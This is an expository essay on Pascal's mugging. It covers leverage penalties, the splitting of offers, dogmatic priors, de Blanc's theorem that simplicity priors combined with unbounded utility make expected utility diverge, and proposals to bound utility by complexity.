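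Hanson's reason is more independent than the others because his counting argument involves neither muggers nor expected utility. One reader of Yudkowsky's post illustrated it with a planet-wide lottery. In a version with smaller numbers, the planet has 10^18 people and one of them wins. As a prank, one person in a million dresses up as a lottery official. There are then 10^12 fake officials and one real one, so a person who opens the door to an official should be almost certain that it is a prankster. She only has to compare how many people have really won with how many only seem to have won.

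The argument works only if an agent reasons as though it were a random member of the whole population and that population is finite. If there are infinitely many people, each of them can decide for a separate group of a million, with the first person taking the first million, the second taking the next million, and so on. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that a theory of rationality should not depend on whether cosmologists currently favour an infinite universe. Yudkowsky answers that if the problems arise only with infinity, perhaps infinity is to blame.

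*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also objects that the penalty makes it absurdly unlikely that people today can do anything about global warming, since fixing it would affect trillions of future people. This confuses the prior with the posterior. About 40 bits of evidence are enough to raise a prior of one in a trillion to even odds, and anyone can get far more than that about which century they live in by looking around.

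Another reader thought the leverage penalty was just the complexity of locating yourself among everyone who exists, since singling out one of N people typically takes log₂ N bits. The penalty would then follow from the simplicity prior, but some people are much easier to locate than others. "The person whom the Matrix Lord asks for five dollars" is a short description no matter how many people exist, so the simplicity prior may favour the special position that the leverage penalty makes unlikely.

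### The victim who cannot believe the sky

Yudkowsky calls someone who keeps disbelieving the mugger even when a giant silhouette appears in the sky a Pascal's Muggle. In his story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives, and the Muggle gives this a probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky. The Muggle accepts that the man is a Matrix Lord but remains certain that he will not save a googolplex of people. The Muggle would need about a googol bits of evidence to believe the promise, and whatever the mugger shows him, the chance that his neurons have rearranged themselves to fake it is always greater than one in a googolplex.

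A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If they are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give everyone alive today enormous influence over the future. The Muggle rejects the equations because they imply this influence. This case is more worrying than the fire in the sky because no one is asking for money, and an agent with a strict enough penalty would reject good physics just because it implies that the agent is important.

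Yudkowsky's first reply is that priors based on leverage are often easy to overcome. If humanity's choices decide the fate of about 10^80 centuries of life, the prior probability of being one of the hundred billion humans who have ever lived is around 10^(−68). Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. Looking around a room is therefore enough if few other beings have experiences like those of people on Earth, because the penalty requires only that an agent's experiences be at least as rare as the influence it claims to have.

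His other reply concerns numbers such as 3^^^3, which make the prior probability too small for any experience to overcome. After the sky opens, the victim still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying but hands over the five dollars. Seeing the sky open was at least a billion times as probable if the mugger was telling the truth, so the probability of the offer being genuine has risen from 1/3^^^3 to at least 10^9/3^^^3, and paying saves at least a billion expected lives. If the mugger had offered to save 3^^^4 lives, the same evidence would have given the same result. The victim therefore responds to evidence in exact proportion to its strength.

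This makes the agent's behaviour sensible, but not its beliefs. The Muggle's colleague could work on dark energy as if her equations mattered while insisting that they were almost certainly false. She could also accept the equations and doubt that she lives before the googolplex of people, since the counting argument limits only the probability that both are true. But then she would have to think she was probably hallucinating or living in a simulation, with no evidence except that her position would otherwise be too important.

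A commenter asked whether bystanders, who have no leverage themselves, could believe the mugger while his victim could not. That disagreement would be strange, because they all see the same fire. Counting how many people could be witnesses avoids it. If each decision on this scale has at most a hundred witnesses, then only about 100 people in N can ever witness one, so the bystanders need a penalty almost as severe as the victim's.

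Yudkowsky remained uneasy about a victim who pays while claiming that the probability of doing any good is about 10^9/3^^^3. If the sky opened in front of him, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start listening. His mugger then argues that he has to pay now. Yudkowsky allows that a century of sensory evidence might have a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10^26). If evidence that strong would make him take the mugger seriously, he must already give the claim a probability of at least about 10^(−10^26), which is far greater than 1/3^^^3.

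The mugger's reasoning is sound for an agent with coherent probabilities, because the probability of a claim can't be lower than the probability of seeing some evidence times the probability of the claim given that evidence. Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent, but thinks this is acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. Such a reasoner can discover that it misjudged a prior, just as a mathematician can discover that an unlikely-looking theorem follows from the axioms. The mugger has to show Yudkowsky the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. This fairly describes how people change their minds, but it gives up on a prior that could settle the matter in advance. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's reason was by far the best he had heard, but he still called the problem "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

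### Promises that have nothing to do with people

The leverage penalty works because the people whose fates are at stake could have been in the decider's position. Some readers of Yudkowsky's original claims about Hanson's idea pointed out that it fails for anything valuable that can't make decisions. Their example was an AI that cares only about paperclips and is offered 3^^^3 of them. Paperclips can't decide anything, so it isn't surprising that the AI is the one deciding, and the promise gets no penalty. An agent who valued only knowledge or beautiful landscapes would be just as vulnerable to mugging.

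One comment in *tactics against antipascal mugging* makes a related objection, that a penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply if the mugger threatens to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3^^^3. Such a penalty also doesn't apply to Bostrom's original case, because the mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal.

A defender can extend the argument to Pascal by counting days instead of people. If Pascal is going to live for another 10^18 days, he decides about the wallet on only one of them, so he should be surprised to find himself on that day. Counting days doesn't extend the argument to very intense suffering, which might last only a moment.

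Yudkowsky suggests applying the argument to all the nodes in a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, whether or not they are agents. Only a tiny share of the nodes can each have a unique influence over 3^^^3 others, so the argument also applies when the things affected are paperclips. But it is harder to see why an agent should reason as though it might have been a paperclip. The lottery argument is convincing because the people who meet fake officials have the same experience as the winner, whereas no paperclip experiences making a decision.

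It is hard to avoid a trade-off between how well the penalty is justified and how much it covers. There is a reason to penalize the number of people, but that leaves out other valuable things. Penalizing utility itself covers everything, but then two agents with the same evidence may need different beliefs because they want different things, as the family requirement already implied.

A mugger can also remove the asymmetry. Suppose he claims that he has simulated the whole history of the world N times and will reward everyone in all the simulations if you pay. N copies of you would then be hearing the same offer, so your position isn't rare. If you think your choice affects only your own copy's world, the benefit doesn't grow with N. But if you think your choice settles what all the copies do, the benefit is N times as large and the leverage penalty no longer cancels it.

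### How fast is fast enough

Even where the decay requirement applies, a rate of 1/u is not enough to keep expected utility finite. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of gaining more than u units is 1/u for every u above 1. The expected gain is the area under the curve of these chances. That area is 1 between 0 and 1, and ln U between 1 and any larger U, so the area up to U is 1 + ln U. This grows without limit as U rises, but slowly. It is about 28.6 for U = 10^12, and each further factor of ten adds only 2.3.

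The expected gain grows slowly but without limit, so it becomes large for payoffs as big as the mugger's. When U is a tower of four threes, it is about 8.4 trillion. The agent satisfies the decay requirement for each separate payoff with C = 1, but violates the all-events version of the Anti-Mugging Axiom. A slightly faster fall in probability is enough to satisfy that version. The expected gain is 11 if the chance of gaining more than u falls as 1/u^1.1, and 2 if it falls as 1/u².

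Another reader of *Pascal's Muggle* hoped to derive the decay from the rule that probabilities add up to 1 alone. If the probability that the universe contains exactly N people were at least 1/N for every large N, the total would be infinite, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. So the probability must fall below 1/N for some large numbers, but these needn't include the numbers muggers name. An agent can assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to 3^3, 3^^3, 3^^^3 and the rest of that series, and zero to all other numbers. These probabilities add up to 1, yet the product of each number and its probability still grows extremely fast along the series.

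Yudkowsky's combined penalty keeps the total expected number of lives finite. If the prior is 2^(−K(N)) for the complexity of the number, multiplied by 1/N for leverage, then the promise of N lives contributes 2^(−K(N)) expected lives. The weights in a simplicity prior never add up to more than 1, so neither do these contributions. The simplicity prior alone doesn't guarantee a finite total, and de Blanc's theorem relies on this.

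To justify the combination, *Pascal's Muggle* describes a reality that would match it. In this picture, every possible universe gets an amount of reality that depends on how simple its program is. That amount is divided equally among everything in the universe, so each part of a universe with 3^^^3 parts gets only 1/3^^^3 of the total. Yudkowsky calls the substance "magical reality fluid" to mark his confusion about it. He also says the picture appeals partly because it makes the sums converge, so it isn't much independent evidence that they should.

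### One promise or a billion

A mugger can gain a great deal from gwern's trick of splitting one large offer into many small ones. Suppose a promise of u units has a probability of 1/u² of being kept, and the mugger wants to offer 10^12 units. A single promise of that size has a probability of 10^(−24) and an expected value of 10^(−12) units. If he instead makes 10^9 promises of 1,000 units, each has a probability of one in a million and an expected value of a thousandth of a unit, so their combined expected value is a million units.

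| Probability of a promise of u | Value of one promise of 10^12 | Value of 10^9 promises of 1,000, judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million, whatever u is | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| 1/u | 1 | 10^9 |
| 1/u² | 10^(−12) | 10^6 |

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues for a prior that falls exactly in proportion to the reward. If the probability falls more slowly, the mugger need only offer more. If it falls faster, he can split the deal, asking for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, and the agent may accept every small deal after refusing the large one. The essay holds that only a linear prior gives the same verdict on the large deal and the series of small ones.

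The table doesn't support this, since splitting multiplies the value by a billion under the 1/u rule. If every promise has an expected value of one dollar, an agent will refuse to pay $20 for one but will pay a penny for each of 2,000. The essay's conclusion holds if the probability depends on the ratio of the price to the reward. If the probability is 0.9 × price/reward, for example, every offer is worth 90 percent of what it costs, however the mugger divides it. But then a man who asks for $40 is twice as likely to keep his word as one who asks for $20 and promises the same reward, and a man who asks for nothing is certain not to deliver.

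The essay adds that an agent who starts out too trusting, with a figure of 1.1 instead of 0.9, will lower that figure each time a mugger fails to deliver, so its losses are finite. But if the first mugger asks for everything the agent owns, the agent could lose it all before it makes any correction.

Avoiding these traps justifies the linear prior only to someone who already wants to avoid being mugged, and the essay itself says the reason should not be ad hoc. It suggests that 3^^^^3 has a short description only because our mathematical language favours it, and that the average length over all possible languages might be 3^^^^3 bits. One participant in a discussion of this idea replied that a number with a short description in one language has a fairly short one in most others. Also, if describing n takes n bits, a simplicity prior gives it a probability of 2^(−n), which falls far faster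 than the 1/n that the linear prior requires. To get 1/n, the description would have to be about log₂ n bits long.

A better answer to splitting is that the stranger will probably keep all of his promises or none, because they all depend on the same honesty and the same supposed powers. Treating them as independent would lead to an unreasonable conclusion. If he made a billion promises, each with a probability of one in a million, the agent would expect him to keep about 1,000 of them and be almost certain that he would keep at least one.

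Treating the promises as correlated doesn't change their total expected value if each still has a probability of one in a million, but it does change which probabilities the 1/u² rule allows. Keeping all billion promises of 1,000 units would deliver 10^12 units, and the rule gives that outcome a probability of 10^(−24). If the mugger keeps either all of them or none, each promise also has a probability of 10^(−24). Their total expected value is then 10^(−12) units, the same as that of the single large promise.

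This still works if the mugger doesn't say in advance how many promises he will make. After n promises the total is 1,000n units, so the whole set is worth 1/(1,000n) units. The first promise is worth a thousandth of a unit, but ten together are worth only a ten-thousandth. Each extra promise makes the earlier ones less believable, so an agent that keeps track of the total will not pay for a second. If the promises fall due one at a time, the agent will also notice when he breaks the first.

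The correlation has an independent justification, because one person's promises have a common cause. That justification would not cover a billion unconnected strangers, but if one in a million of them kept such promises, paying each less than a thousandth of a unit would be a good investment. The harder case is a crowd with an unknown connection, like the silent colleagues who made Hiller and Hasan's Pascal keep changing his formula.

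### Dogmatism as a starting assumption

Philosophers often call extreme confidence that huge payoffs are not on offer "dogmatism", usually as a criticism, but some recent defenders accept the label. They start from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, in which Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule of choice must risk almost anything for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff (recklessness), turn down plainly good gambles (timidity), or rank options inconsistently. Dogmatism looks like a way out because the agent keeps its rule of choice but begins with priors under which reckless gambles rarely arise. These priors make the probability of large effects fall in proportion to their size and give infinite payoffs a probability of zero.

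Defenders point out that such an agent still acts sensibly on ordinary long shots. In a close election with N voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly 1 in N, and the result affects about N people, so voting can be worthwhile. The agent has to ignore only those small probabilities that have no specific reason behind them.

An obvious objection is that dogmatism is motivated reasoning. People should look at the world, form beliefs and then decide what to do, whereas the dogmatist picks beliefs for the decisions they lead to. Defenders answer that Occam's razor faces the same objection. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely to begin with, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. To learn anything from the first 99, one must assume beforehand that simple patterns are more likely, and experience can't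 justify this assumption without relying on it. People accept Occam's razor because they couldn't get by without it, and defenders propose accepting a dogmatic prior for the same reason.

One critic replied that usefulness doesn't even single out Occam's razor, since a person could favour simple hypotheses in general, make an exception for one complicated favourite, and still learn almost everything that others learn. The defender had no answer to this. It is a serious problem for the analogy, because many other rates of decay would also stop the mugger, and usefulness gives no reason to prefer 1/u. We also need dogmatism less than we need some preference among patterns. Nobody could learn that the next toss will probably be heads without such a preference, but an agent without dogmatism could still learn about coins, and could deal with muggers by putting a ceiling on utility.

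Another critic thought that a minimally sceptical person should never give anything a probability of zero, since a powerful demon might be deceiving them about everything. The defender replied that subjective probabilities have little meaning apart from decisions. On this view, giving an infinite payoff a probability of zero only describes how the agent will act, and does not declare the payoff inconceivable. This reply removes the appearance of arrogance, but it also gives up the claim that the payoff really is that unlikely. If the probability only records a decision not to act on certain possibilities, it needs the same defence as a rule for ignoring them.

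The defenders of dogmatism accept that it avoids the paradox without refuting it. If God told an agent the true probability of an enormous payoff, a dogmatic prior would give the agent no reason to refuse the gamble, and the agent would still have to choose between recklessness and timidity.

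## Why simplicity priors conflict with unbounded utility

A simplicity prior makes complicated stories improbable, but it does not make enormous payoffs improbable enough to ignore. Peter de Blanc proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). If an agent has a prior like Solomonoff's and an unbounded utility function that a program can calculate, the sum that defines the expected utility of an act it has not yet tested does not converge. The proof also bears on the balance and decay requirements, because it shows how large the terms of the sum are and how fast probabilities would have to fall to shrink them.

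### What the theorem assumes

De Blanc's agent faces an environment that turns each natural number into another natural number, like a machine with infinitely many numbered buttons and a display. The agent has pressed a finite set of buttons, I, recorded the numbers that appeared, and is now considering an untested button, k. A hypothesis f specifies what every button would show, p(f) is its probability, and U gives the utility of each displayed number. The expected utility of pressing k is the sum of p(f) × U(f(k)) over all hypotheses.

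A function is computable if some program calculates it. Put all programs in a numbered list, and let φ_n be the function that program n calculates. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The hypotheses include every computable function that gives an output for every button and matches the record for the buttons in I.
2. Some computable function p̄ satisfies 0 < p̄(n) ≤ p(φ_n) whenever program n calculates one of these hypotheses.
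3. Some unbounded computable function Ū satisfies |Ū(m)| ≤ |U(m)| for every output m.

A simplicity prior easily meets the condition on probabilities. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, but a hypothesis's complexity is at most the length of any program for it, plus a constant. The length of program n therefore gives a computable lower bound on the probability. Priors that fall much faster also meet the condition. For example, p̄(n) could be 1/(3^...^3) with n arrows between the 3s, which is already 1/3^^^^3 for program 4.

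The condition on utility covers an agent who values n happy days at n or at the logarithm of n. The utilities need not be computable, as long as some unbounded computable function stays below their absolute values.

### The proof

An ordinary simplicity prior fails because, in up-arrow notation, each extra arrow enlarges a number far more than it lengthens the number's description, as in Yudkowsky's threat. If U(m) = m, and button k might show the number written as 3, then n arrows, then 3, the probability of that outcome times its utility grows without limit as n rises.

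A prior that penalizes payoffs written in up-arrow notation would not resolve the conflict. De Blanc's proof rules out every fix of this kind, because as programs get longer, the largest numbers they can print grow faster than any computable penalty.

To see this, let B(x) be the largest number that any of programs 0 to x prints on input k, ignoring programs that never stop. Suppose that some computable function f is at least B(x) for all but finitely many x. Adding a large enough constant to f gives a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. But Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program works out its own number in the list, m, and prints F(m) whatever its input. (Programs that print their own source code use the same trick.) Since this program is one of programs 0 to m, B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts F being larger than B everywhere. So B exceeds every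 computable function infinitely often.

The next step turns these large numbers into hypotheses about the machine. It builds a new program, G(n), from each program n. If someone presses a button in I, G(n) outputs the recorded number. For any other button, it runs program n on k, then searches through 0, 1, 2 and so on for a number y at which |Ū(y)| is at least as large as the result, and outputs y. If program n stops, G(n) gives an output for every button and fits all the data, so the agent must count it as a hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the absolute value of the utility of pressing k is at least as large as the number that program n prints.

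Writing G(n) only requires copying the text of program n into a template, so a program can do it without knowing whether program n ever stops. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1/p̄(G(n)) for n up to x. This function is computable, so B(x) exceeds q(x) for infinitely many x. For each of these, let u be the program that printed B(x). Then

|utility of pressing k under G(u)| ≥ B(x) ≥ q(x) ≥ 1 / (probability of G(u)).

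Multiplying the utility by the probability gives a term in the expected utility sum with absolute value at least 1. Because B(x) grows without limit, the utilities do too, so these terms must come from infinitely many different hypotheses. An infinite sum converges only if its terms approach zero, so the expected utility does not converge.

The same argument works if we replace q(x) with a million times q(x), because that function is also computable. Infinitely many terms therefore have a size of at least a million, and no number B bounds them all. This violates even the single-outcome version of the Anti-Mugging Axiom, which the St. Petersburg game satisfies.

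If an agent has a simplicity prior and unbounded utility, neither paying the mugger nor refusing has a defined expected utility, so expected utility theory does not rank one above the other. A real machine would have to stop adding terms at some point, and its choice would depend on where it stopped. Because the terms have no upper limit, including one more hypothesis could always reverse that choice.

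### Why pairing good and bad outcomes does not help

In the balanced version of the Pasadena game, the products of probability and payoff shrink towards zero. Their total depends on the order of addition, but each order in the earlier table gives one. De Blanc's series is worse because it has infinitely many terms of size at least 1, so no order gives a finite total.

Suppose the agent's prior is balanced and the terms are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The running total goes 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 and never converges. Pairing each gain with its matching loss before summing would give zero, but as with the Pasadena game, that grouping is an extra rule that needs its own justification.

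The agent could instead compare two buttons one hypothesis at a time. In de Blanc's construction, every untested button shows the same enormous number, so those hypotheses contribute nothing to the difference between two such buttons. But this method fails if the construction is changed slightly. Suppose the new program shows the enormous number only for button k and 0 for every other untested button, with the search set slightly higher to allow for the utility of 0. The difference between button k and another untested button then includes infinitely many terms of size at least 1. These hypotheses are like the mugger's, in which only someone who hands over the wallet gets the reward.

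### How fast probabilities would have to fall

Suppose an agent gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability and has an unbounded computable utility function. Its expected utilities can be finite only if its prior has no positive computable lower bound. This means that for any positive function a program can calculate, however quickly it falls, the prior must be lower on some hypotheses. The alternative is to give some hypotheses zero probability.

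| Prior of program n, before scaling the total to 1 | Does it have a positive computable lower bound? | Does the expected utility of pressing k converge? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K), the simplicity prior | Yes | No |
| 2^(−n) | Yes | No |
| 1 divided by 3, n arrows, 3 | Yes | No |
| 2^(−n) divided by (1 + the size of the utility of pressing k) | No | Yes |

The prior 2^(−n) is still not enough, even though it penalizes long programs far more than a simplicity prior does. A program 100 bits long is around number 10^30 in the list, so its prior is about 2^(−10^30) instead of 2^(−100). The prior in the last row succeeds because it depends on what the program prints, which limits the nth term to 2^(−n). This prior has no computable lower bound because calculating the penalty means running the program, and no general method can tell whether a program will stop.

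The decay requirement is therefore consistent, but it cannot follow from counting bits alone. The agent needs a further rule that depends on the payoff, such as the leverage penalty.

A prior of this sort has drawbacks besides making beliefs depend on values. With a simplicity prior, the length of a hypothesis indicates roughly how much evidence would make it believable. Without a computable lower bound, there is no general method for working out how much evidence a given hypothesis would need.

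The penalty must also cover every act the agent might consider. If it depends only on the payoff for button k, it does not penalize hypotheses on which button k shows 0 and the next button shows an enormous number. The expected utility of pressing the next button then fails to converge, by the same proof.

### A counterexample that left out too much

*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on LessWrong, led to a long dispute about the theorem. The post, written by someone who could not follow all of the mathematics, tries to construct a case in which the theorem fails. The agent assigns utility m to a payoff of m, so its utility is unbounded. For i = 1, 2, 3, …, hypothesis i has probability 3/4^i and predicts that button k pays f_i(k) = (2(1 − 1/2^k))^i. The probabilities add up to 1. Hypothesis i never predicts a payoff above 2^i, so it contributes at most 3/2^i to any button's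 expected utility. That expected utility is therefore at most 3 for every button, and it is exactly 1.8 for button 2.

Critics replied that the author could not choose which hypotheses the agent considers. De Blanc's theorem concerns an agent that considers every computable function consistent with its data, while the author's agent considers only one family of them. The author answered that a counterexample may use any case the theorem covers, and challenged the critics to show that the theorem did not cover this one.

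One of them did so by describing a function that agrees with f_4 on every button the agent has tested and gives −k for every other button. If f_4 is consistent with the data, so is this function, yet it is missing from the family. The author conceded and added a note to the post saying that the counterexample failed.

Although the counterexample fails, it shows that expected utility can converge if an agent may drop hypotheses. A participant thought it reasonable to drop those whose only merit is that nothing has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011.

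Finding a principled way to choose which hypotheses to drop is harder. Suppose a program can list all the hypotheses the agent keeps, f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on, each of which gives an output for every button. Define g to match the recorded data and, for the nth untested button, to output one more than f_n does. Then g is computable but differs from every hypothesis on the list. An agent that keeps only the hypotheses on such a list therefore gives zero probability to some computable world that the evidence allows.

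Dropping only strange hypotheses like g would not be enough. Under a simplicity prior, the sum diverges even if we count only the hypotheses on which button k shows the number written as 3, n arrows, 3, and each of these has a short description. The agent would have to rule out simple hypotheses because the utilities they predict are too large, which is a stricter form of the decay requirement.

Another commenter thought that people tend to oversell the theorem, because it applies only if we can calculate a bound for program n before knowing whether program n is a meaningful hypothesis. This describes the theorem's limits fairly, but a prior based on program length allows that calculation, so the theorem still applies to Solomonoff's method.

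### Repeated interaction

The agent with the buttons chooses once, but de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that alternates between acting and observing forever. The environment determines each perception from all the agent's actions so far, and the agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action after any history. The agent again assigns every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower bound.

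The utility function now assigns a value to the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc calls it computably unbounded from above if a program can compute, from some finite opening stretches of perceptions, a minimum utility for every sequence that begins that way, and if these minimums can be arbitrarily high. The expected utility of every policy is then plus infinity or undefined. If the utility function is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. The proof uses environments that produce the same perceptions the agent has had so far, then deliver perceptions worth at least as much as the largest number printed by any of the first j programs.

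De Blanc acknowledges "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption" in his abstract, and in the paper he singles out the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares this to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem does not apply as it stands to an agent that cares about the world, and de Blanc thought that whether expected utility converges for such an agent would depend on its utility function.

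This exception seems to offer little help against the mugger. The proof needs a mechanical way to write, for any number M, a hypothesis that fits the data and is worth more than M. Perceptions are one source of such hypotheses. Bostrom's Pascal provides another because he counts every happy day equally, and any number can replace M in "this man comes from the Seventh Dimension and will deliver M happy days." *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues for a similar result from different assumptions, the first being that the universe runs on a Turing machine. It concludes that an agent that combines Solomonoff induction with unbounded utility has no convergent expected utility for any decision, which it calls chronic Pascal's mugging.

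More recent work on universal agents has widened the choice of utility functions without admitting unbounded ones. The standard model is AIXI, an idealized agent that forms beliefs using Solomonoff's method and maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows any continuous utility function over histories of actions and perceptions in place of rewards. Continuity means that as a history unfolds, the utilities of all its possible continuations converge to a single value.

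When each step has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions, every continuous utility function is bounded. If one were unbounded, utility would be unbounded across the continuations of at least one of the finitely many first steps. The same would be true of some second step after it, and so on. Together these steps would form an infinite history. Continuity requires that, as initial segments of this history get longer, the utilities of their continuations approach the utility of the history itself, but those utilities would remain unbounded however long the segment.

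Wyeth and Hutter need continuity to guarantee that a best policy exists. In their example of a problem without continuity, an agent receives 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at time t, and nothing if it never presses it. Pressing one step later is always better, much as it is always worth asking Pascal's Reformed Mugger for one more util, although the agent's payoff here never exceeds 1.

### Utilities that no program can calculate

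De Blanc also suggests avoiding the theorem by using an uncomputable utility function. However, the theorem applies whenever some unbounded computable function stays below the utilities in size. It therefore still applies to an agent that values n happy days at n plus some uncomputable fraction, because n is such a function. To avoid the theorem, an unbounded utility function must rise too slowly or too irregularly for any unbounded computable function to stay below it.

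De Blanc gives the example of an agent that values a sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity. He states that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is true for his illustrative prior, which gives program i probability 2^(−i). Describing program i takes roughly log₂ i bits, so it contributes about (log₂ i)/2^i to the expected utility, and the sum of these contributions is finite.

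A theorem in Tadaki (2008), *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, implies that the remark fails for the ordinary simplicity prior. The theorem shows that the expected complexity under a simplicity prior, which is the sum of K(s) × 2^(−K(s)) over all finite bit strings s, is infinite. If the sum were finite, dividing each term by it would give a new set of probabilities that programs can approximate from below. A simplicity prior is never smaller than any such set by more than a constant factor, but the new probabilities would exceed it by a factor that grows with K, which is a contradiction. Tadaki proves the same for functions of K that grow more slowly, so valuing the logarithm of complexity would not help.

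Even with a prior that makes the sum converge, this agent would have odd values. If 3^^^^3 has a description of 100 bits, the agent prefers a typical hundred-digit number to it, because that number takes about 332 bits to describe. The agent also could not always tell which of two outcomes it preferred. If a program could always pick the more complex of two strings, it could find the most complex string of any given length by comparing all the strings of that length. The program would then be a short description of a string that has no short description, which is a contradiction.

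The difficulty extends beyond complexity. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild proves that an agent has a computable utility function if its preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and, for any simple gamble, a procedure can list everything the agent prefers to it and everything the agent likes less. An agent whose utilities no program can calculate must therefore violate one of the axioms or have preferences that no procedure can list in this way. Such a utility function might keep an expected value finite in theory, but nobody could use it to decide whether to pay the mugger.

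A bounded utility function avoids the theorem without any of these devices. If every outcome has a utility between −M and M, the terms in the expected utility sum have a total size of at most M, whatever hypotheses the agent includes. De Blanc calls this perhaps the simplest approach, but the agent must then accept that, past some point, further happy days or lives add almost no utility.

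## Limiting utility itself

A fixed ceiling on utility stops the mugger, but an agent close enough to the ceiling will treat a billion further lives as worth almost nothing. One forum proposal tries to avoid this by letting the limit rise with the complexity of the outcome, so that rich and varied worlds can be worth a great deal while 3^^^^3 copies of one thing cannot.

### Utility that rises only with complexity

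Michael Vassar suggested that any number of identical lives should count as one life. A mugger could not then threaten 3^^^^3 deaths that each counted separately, because there are not that many possible distinct humans. But the mugger could still threaten 3^^^^3 units of disutility. In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, komponisto generalized Vassar's idea to cover that threat by proposing that the magnitude of an outcome's utility can be no larger than the outcome's Kolmogorov complexity. A scenario containing 3^^^^3 units of disutility would then take at least 3^^^^3 bits to describe, so its probability under a simplicity prior would be at most about 2^(−3^^^^3).

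With this limit, a scenario of K bits contributes at most K × 2^(−K) to expected utility. For 10 bits that is about a hundredth of a unit, and for 100 bits about 8 × 10^(−29).

The user ata objected that bits and units of utility have no common scale. Doubling every utility, or adding 1,000 to all of them, leaves an agent's preferences unchanged but can move a utility above or below the limit. JGWeissman replied that the proposal needs only some constant α such that no outcome's utility exceeds α times its complexity. That makes the requirement coherent, but it no longer prevents mugging by itself. If α is 3^^^^3, a 100-bit scenario may be worth 100 × 3^^^^3 units, so the mugger can again promise enough utility to outweigh the improbability of the claim.

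JGWeissman also doubted that the limit could determine what anyone should want. If our real values violated it, he would not call a machine unfriendly for following them. Komponisto answered that our real values must satisfy the limit, since we are not inclined to give in to the mugger. That argument rests on the mugging case alone. Another commenter offered more independent support, arguing that complexity is valuable for its own sake and that simple pleasures shouldn't yield unlimited utility. But a critic in the same thread pointed out that when people say human values are complex, they mean that no short formula captures what humans want. It doesn't follow that the amount of what they want must be hard to compress.

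A world's complexity also need not increase with the amount of good it contains. A short program can print every string of a million bits, although printing just one of them usually takes a program of about a million bits. Suppose each string describes a different happy life. A world with one typical life could be worth up to a million times α, while a world with all of them could be worth at most a few hundred times α.

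Large numbers of identical things raise the same difficulty. One participant thought that N paperclips take about log₂ N bits to describe, so for a machine devoted to paperclips, each additional one would at least add less value. But 3^^^3, like the mugger's other numbers, can be described in far fewer bits than this formula gives. As jimrandomh noted, an agent that wants paperclips and doesn't care whether they differ would still be open to mugging. Under the proposal, one can only call such an agent's utility function unacceptable, which doesn't protect the agent.

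### The sum that still diverges

The limit satisfies the single-outcome version of the Anti-Mugging Axiom, because K × 2^(−K) is at most 1/2 for every positive whole number K. It fails the all-events version if utilities rise to their limits, because the sum of K × 2^(−K) over all strings is infinite, as Tadaki proved.

One distribution that shows why gives each whole number n from 2 upwards a probability proportional to 1/(n × (log₂ n)²), which is possible because these terms have a finite sum. The simplicity prior 2^(−K), which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the universal distribution, gives every number at least as much probability as this, up to a constant factor. Multiplying 1/(n × (log₂ n)²) by a complexity of about log₂ n leaves 1/(n × log₂ n), whose sum over all n is infinite. Where the simplicity prior gives a number more probability than this, the product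 is larger still, because K falls only as the logarithm of the probability rises. The sum grows extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, the sum of 1/(n × ln n) is only about 6 by the time n reaches 10^100.

Tadaki's theorem also covers any infinite set of strings that a program can list, so the agent can't avoid the problem by ignoring most possibilities. If it considered only offers written as 3, n arrows, 3, and each was worth as much as its limit allows, their total would still be infinite. If harms on the same scale were included too, the expected utility of paying would be undefined.

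### What a complexity limit does to a computable agent

Wei Dai's search through all possible scenarios for one with a given utility, used earlier to find the opposite of a promise, is a bigger problem here. It shows that a complexity-limited utility function must have a ceiling if a program can calculate it. Suppose it had no ceiling. For any number N, a search would eventually find an outcome worth at least N. The description "the first outcome on the list worth at least N" takes c + K(N) bits, where c covers the utility function and the search. The limit then requires N to be at most α × (c + K(N)). Whatever α and c are, some N with a short enough description violates this.

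Komponisto accepted that utilities tied to complexity would be uncomputable, and Wei Dai withdrew the argument in that form. The limit can still be useful in practice, because a short description of an outcome proves that its complexity is low. An agent that hears "3^^^3 identical happy lives" can tell at once that the limit on their utility is small. But it can't, in general, confirm that an outcome is complex enough to justify a high utility.

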